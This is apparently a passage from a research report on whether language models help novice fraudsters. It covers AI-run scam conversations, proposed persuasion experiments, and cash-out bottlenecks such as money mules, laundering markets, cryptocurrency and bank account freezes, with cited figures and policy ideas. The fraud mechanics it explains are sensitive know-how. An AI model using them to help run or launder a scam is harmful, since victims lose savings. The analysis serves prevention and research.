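A fraud that seeks small, quick payments probably no longer needs a skilled person to handle the conversation. In the donation experiment, a model got real people to give small sums, and in the marketplace simulations, several current models asked for money as part of a common fraud. No published experiment has tested whether models can get real buyers to pay in advance in a simulated scam.

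It is more doubtful that a model can keep up the deception for a beginner when large sums are involved. Compounds still give the final phase to senior staff, and the insiders' reasons for this are sensible. Whoever handles this phase has to notice when a victim is becoming nervous, respond to resistance and keep the conversation consistent with what the fake investment site shows. Victims may also lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars over several payments, so the scammer has to persuade them more than once.

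However, the compounds' practice doesn't prove that models can't do this work. If a model can handle the earlier conversation for a few dollars instead of weeks of labour, a group can tolerate more mistakes from it. A beginner has even less reason to wait for a model as good as a senior scammer, because the model only has to do better than the beginner would without any experience.

An experiment could test the final request for money separately from the trust-building before it. Volunteers who had agreed to possible deception would spend a week talking to the same disguised model. Researchers would then randomly assign the model, a beginner with a prepared script, a beginner using the model, or an experienced salesperson to ask each volunteer for money. If the salesperson did much better than the model, the final step would still need skill. If the model did about as well, the compounds'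 senior staff might owe their position more to caution than to ability.

The volunteers should earn the money, perhaps £50, during the study, because people may be more careful with earnings than with an unexpected bonus. They should also receive several requests of increasing size and have real reasons to keep the money. If 20 per cent of one group paid and 30 per cent of another, the researchers would need about 290 volunteers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is more than 13 times as many people as completed the whole seven-day experiment.

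Phone calls need a separate test, since hesitation and tone of voice may matter more than in text. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), volunteers played company employees, received invented confidential information and answered calls without knowing that the callers were AI. The same design could test whether people are more suspicious of a request for money made by voice than by text.

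No ethical experiment can put someone's life savings at risk, so evidence about the largest thefts will have to come from investigations. Police who seize a scammer's devices could compare the messages just before each payment with the records of any model the scammer used. Managers of the scam compounds have money at stake and can see which approach brings in more. If they began giving the final phase to models while experienced staff were still available, that would be strong evidence that models can handle it.

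## Getting paid and laundering the money: does this stay hard whatever the model can do?

A beginner needs an account to receive the victim's money. Their own is easy to trace, and using someone else's means finding that person and trusting them with the money. Either way, the beginner has to move the money before a bank blocks the account or recalls the payment. A language model produces text, which is no substitute for a bank account, a reliable accomplice or enough time to move the money. Cash-out may therefore stay hard for beginners however good models become.

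### Why stolen bank passwords were cheap

Florêncio and Herley made this argument in 2011, in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* They started from a US rule that limits a customer's loss from a fraudulent electronic transfer to $50. They argued that banks can afford such a rule only if it is very hard to move money out of an account irreversibly and without a trace. Otherwise any customer could send money to a secret account of their own, blame a thief and claim a refund.

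A thief with a stolen password can therefore get into the account but can't easily keep the money, which is why thieves use mules. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief transfers $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 and sends on $8,100 in a form that nobody can reverse. When the victim complains, the bank takes back the first transfer. The victim has lost nothing, the thief has $8,100, and the mule owes $8,100.

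Mules were scarce partly because most lasted for only one transfer. One network of infected computers was collecting bank passwords at a rate of about 300,000 a year, and using them all would have taken about as many mules. Florêncio and Herley had already argued in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) that the bottleneck was recruiting mules rather than stealing passwords.

Prices also suggested that most of the value lay in cash-out. Sellers offered stolen logins for at most about 5 per cent of the money in the account, and anyone able to empty the accounts would have had little reason to sell so cheaply. But these were asking prices, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no published report of a completed sale. They also limited their argument to US consumer accounts and to payments the customer hadn't made.

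### Three banks behind most of the spam

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) found a similar bottleneck in the trade in pills, replica watches and pirated software advertised by spam email. This was not quite fraud, because the sellers usually delivered something, but they too needed websites and a way to take money. The researchers collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam and placed more than 100 orders. The 76 payments they could trace went to only 13 banks, and three banks handled the payments for over 95 per cent of the goods advertised in the spam.

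The sellers could get a new web address for as little as a dollar and rent a new host on demand, but a new merchant account, which lets a shop take card payments, took days or weeks to arrange. Levchenko and colleagues concluded that closing merchant accounts would hurt the trade more than removing websites.

Brand owners and card networks soon tried it. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales programmes for two years and found that one focused campaign had nearly ended card sales of counterfeit software. A less careful campaign against online pharmacies did less damage. Some programmes closed, while others turned to riskier ways of taking payment and completed fewer orders. The surviving sellers also found countermeasures, so brand owners and card networks had to keep up the pressure.

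In the spam trade, most senders had no merchant account and didn't need one. They worked for sales programmes that supplied the shop, took the payments and paid them a commission, typically 30 to 50 per cent of each sale. Banking was a bottleneck for the trade as a whole, but it didn't keep out a newcomer whom a programme accepted. If fraud groups offered similar terms, a beginner could use a model to find victims and leave the group to collect and launder the money.

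### When victims make the payment themselves

British banks distinguish unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the customer makes the payment, from authorised fraud, in which the offender tricks the customer into making it. Florêncio and Herley wrote about the unauthorised kind, which still seems hard to profit from. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* that its members stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025. Losses through online, telephone and mobile banking fell by 27 per cent to £104.4 million.

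By contrast, losses to authorised fraud rose by 19 per cent to £576.4 million, across about 248,000 cases. Losses to romance, investment and purchase scams were the highest on record.

Part of the reason may be how long victims take to complain. Someone who sees an unknown transfer will probably call the bank that day, but UK Finance notes that victims of romance and investment scams sometimes take years to realise they have been defrauded. Because a bank can't recall a payment until someone questions it, fraudsters have the most time to cash out in the frauds that depend most on conversation, which are also where a model can help most.

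Even a prompt complaint may come too late. *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025), a paper for the British think tank RUSI, examines £7.2 million that left mule accounts at Lloyds Bank in the summer of 2024. Nearly 28 per cent of the money paid into the accounts was gone within 15 minutes, and another 25 per cent within the hour. Less than 15 per cent was still there after a day. These figures come from one bank, which also funded the research, and cover only the mule accounts it had identified.

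Banks and police sometimes stop or recover most of the money. In 2024, a Singaporean company sent $42.3 million to a fake supplier's account in Timor-Leste, and INTERPOL helped the two countries recover about $41 million of it. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from American organisations in which banks blocked or reversed transfers worth about $4 million out of $5 million.

Cases like these are probably unusual, since a company that loses millions is likely to notice and get help quickly. An operation in 40 countries between April and August 2025 blocked 68,000 bank accounts and recovered $439 million, about 0.1% of the $442 billion INTERPOL cites as the world's fraud losses for the year. The comparison is rough, because the operation covered only five months and seven types of crime, but it suggests offenders keep most of what they take.

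### What free conversation does to the money kept

The amount an offender keeps from one victim is

money kept = amount taken × share not blocked × (1 − launderer's fee).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each victim sends £1,000, 60 per cent of the money gets past the banks, and a launderer charges 30 per cent of what arrives. The offender keeps £1,000 × 0.6 × 0.7 = £420 per victim. If a model handles every conversation, the offender saves time but still keeps £420. A more persuasive model might raise the amount each victim sends, but it wouldn't change the share that gets past the banks or the launderer's cut.

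A model can also increase the number of victims. Suppose it raises the number of people a beginner can persuade to pay from 4 a month to 40. If the beginner can use three accounts a month, and banks freeze each one after four payments, only 12 of the 40 victims can pay.

| Invented case | Payments per month | Kept per payment | Kept per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 4 | £420 | £1,680 |
| With a model | 12 | £420 | £5,040 |
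| With a model; only 30% gets past the banks | 12 | £210 | £2,520 |
| With a model; banks freeze accounts after two payments | 6 | £420 | £2,520 |
| With a model; both of these controls | 6 | £210 | £1,260 |

The model makes the beginner ten times as good at persuading people but only triples the income. With both controls in place, the beginner with the model earns less than someone without one did before the banks introduced them. The model would still be worth having, because a beginner without one would now make only £840.

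This result depends on the beginner having only three accounts. If a laundering service could supply as many accounts as the beginner needed, all 40 victims could pay and the beginner would keep £16,800 a month.

### Can a stranger buy laundering?

Fraudsters can buy help with getting paid and laundering the money. Europol describes a shift from large criminal marketplaces to smaller, specialised ones, some of which sell bank accounts to fraudsters. INTERPOL describes marketplaces that offer laundering alongside phishing tools, fake trading platforms and chatbots for winning victims' trust. In one pattern it has seen, scam centres in Southeast Asia buy phishing kits from Eastern Europe and then pay networks in South Asia to launder the proceeds.

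These customers are organised groups, and a beginner is in a weaker position. Florêncio and Herley argued that nobody can enforce a contract in a criminal market, so dealing with strangers is very risky. This doesn't seem to have changed much. Europol reports that mistrust is widespread and that "exit scams", in which a marketplace's operators close it and take their users' money, remain endemic.

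Hiring a launderer is riskier than buying a ready-made kit. A fraudster who buys a bad kit loses what it cost, but one who hires a launderer hands over all the proceeds and may get nothing back.

In the example, £600 of each £1,000 theft gets past the banks, and the launderer's fee is £180. A launderer who keeps the whole £600 gains an extra £420 at once but loses £180 on every later theft the customer would have brought. If nothing else matters, dealing honestly earns the launderer more only when they expect at least three more thefts from the same customer.

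A scam compound easily meets that condition, but a beginner with one victim doesn't. One who uses a model to bring in a dozen victims a month may be worth keeping as a customer, so a model could make laundering easier to buy without helping with the laundering itself. The beginner would still have to get through the first few transactions, when the launderer has no reason to expect more business.

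Some small frauds don't need a launderer. The seller of the free patio furniture, for example, could take the delivery fees directly, at least until complaints reached the bank.

### Cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency is the biggest change since Florêncio and Herley wrote. A victim who sends it to an offender can't ask a bank to reverse the payment, and the offender doesn't need a mule's bank account to receive it. INTERPOL writes that laundering through cryptocurrency makes it "nearly impossible" to recover money lost to investment frauds in Asia and the Pacific.

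Most people can't pay their rent with cryptocurrency, so the offender has to turn it into ordinary money at some point. Exchanges that follow the rules check their customers' identities. Offenders who want to avoid these checks depend on exchanges in places with weak rules, or on services that hide where the money came from. Europol and its partners closed one such service, Cryptomixer, in November 2025. It had processed more than €1.3 billion in bitcoin since 2016, and police seized over €25 million.

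Offenders also still want to use other people's names. Europol warns that children may unknowingly launder money by renting out their cryptocurrency wallets or accepting "gifts" from criminals.

Cryptocurrency therefore replaces some accomplices with others. It also moves part of the difficulty to an earlier stage, because many victims have never owned any and need help to buy it. Models are good at explaining an unfamiliar process patiently. The victim's bank may still notice a large payment to an exchange, but once the money has left the bank, cashing out this way is probably easier for a beginner than the older studies imply.

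### Could a model find the mules?

Text can sometimes recruit an accomplice, because many money mules don't know that they are helping a criminal. Florêncio and Herley describe mules who believed they had found a job working from home for a foreign company. Persuading someone to take such a job is done by writing and talking, so a model that can win a victim's trust could presumably win a mule's trust too.

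Offenders also turn victims into money mules. INTERPOL reports that investment fraudsters in the Middle East and North Africa have pressured victims into letting stolen money pass through their accounts. If a model is already talking to the victim, applying this pressure takes little extra work.

INTERPOL doesn't describe any case in which a model recruited a mule. The nearest example may be the Poipet network's use of ChatGPT to write job advertisements for scam workers. Fraudsters would have to keep recruiting mules if each account lasts for only a few payments, and a mule can keep the money or go to the police.

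British figures don't yet show whether money mules are becoming easier to find. *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026), by Cifas, which runs the UK's national fraud database, reports more than 13,000 mule cases in the first half of 2026, up 69 per cent on a year earlier. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* attributes some of the increase to better detection and a new category for reporting mules. Filings had fallen by 17 per cent a year earlier, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat*.

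The 69 per cent rise implies about 7,700 cases in the first half of 2025. Cifas reports more than 22,000 for all of 2025 under the new category, which would leave over 14,000 for the second half. If these figures all count the same thing, the number of cases fell slightly in early 2026.

Beginners could also try to do without mules by opening accounts under false names. INTERPOL reports that criminal marketplaces sell "synthetic identity kits" with AI-generated faces and voices. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection, say in a foreword to UK Finance's report that criminals use deepfakes when opening accounts, but they don't say how often this works. Europol says fraudsters exploit how quickly online-only banks accept new customers.

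At Lloyds, though, about 60 per cent of the known mule accounts were more than a year old, and about 20 per cent were more than five. Westmore and Owen infer that criminals prefer established accounts, at least at traditional banks, because unusual payments are harder to spot in them. A forged document can't give a new account a history. False accounts may matter more at newer firms. One firm, unnamed in the paper, received 20 per cent of the money that mules at Lloyds sent on through the UK's instant payment system.

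### What banks and platforms can do

If the number of usable accounts limits how much a beginner can steal, banks can do the most good by finding those accounts sooner. An account that lasts for two payments instead of four can take money from only half as many victims, however many conversations a model can hold. Better detection of scam messages helps less if the offender already has more victims ready to pay than the accounts can handle.

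The UK has given banks a financial reason to look for mule accounts. Since October 2024, they have had to refund most victims of authorised fraud, up to £85,000, and the firms that sent and received the money share the cost. Seers, reporting for Reuters in 2026, writes that no other country requires this.

It is too early to tell how much the rule has reduced fraud. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) describes an independent study, published by the UK's payments regulator, which found that the regulator's policies reduced losses in their first year. But UK Finance's figures show losses rising in 2025. Both could be right if the study compared losses with what they would have been without the policies, or if the two cover different payments. UK Finance also points out that refunds don't take money back from offenders, though it has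 an interest in stressing this because its members pay for the refunds and want technology companies to share the cost.

Checks by the sender's bank work better against some frauds than others. British banks warn customers when the name they type doesn't match the account. This can stop someone from paying a fake invoice, and payments redirected this way fell from over half of authorised fraud losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. The check does little for a victim who believes in a fake investment and has the right name for the account. Only the receiving bank can see that a student's account has started taking in large sums from strangers and emptying within minutes.

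Online platforms could help by removing advertisements that recruit money mules. An offer of money for the use of a bank account should be easier to recognise than friendly chat in a romance scam. People under 30 account for 57 per cent of British mule cases, so warnings in schools and universities can reach many likely recruits.

Banks that freeze accounts more quickly will freeze some that belong to honest customers, and some of the mules they catch will be victims too. As banks tighten their controls on transfers, Westmore and Owen expect criminals to rely more on routes such as debit-card purchases, which made up about a fifth of the payments out of the Lloyds mule accounts.

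### Mule prices and recovery rates

The price of mules would be one of the best tests of whether cash-out is the bottleneck. If it is, offenders who use models to find more victims should compete for launderers and drive up the share launderers take. If that share stays flat or falls while fraud grows, laundering capacity must be keeping up, and the difficulty of cashing out protects the public less than argued here.

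The price of victims should move in the opposite direction. The password thieves described by Florêncio and Herley asked for at most 5 per cent of the money in an account, while spammers earned 30 to 50 per cent of each sale. The share that goes to whoever finds the victims is a rough guide to how scarce victims are compared with ways of getting paid, so it should shrink if models make victims easy to find.

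Advertised prices won't be enough, for the reasons Florêncio and Herley gave. Researchers would need records of completed deals, which police could get from seized phones and the accounts of laundering services they shut down. Those records might also show how often launderers cheated new customers, and whether customers who brought many victims got better treatment.

Banks could make their recovery rates more useful by reporting, for each type of fraud, how long victims took to complain, how much of the money the bank froze, and how many payments each mule account received before it closed. They would need to keep the same definitions for several years, which recent counts of mules have not done. A steady rise in payments per account would be an early warning that the limit on beginners was weakening, even if the number of mules stayed the same.
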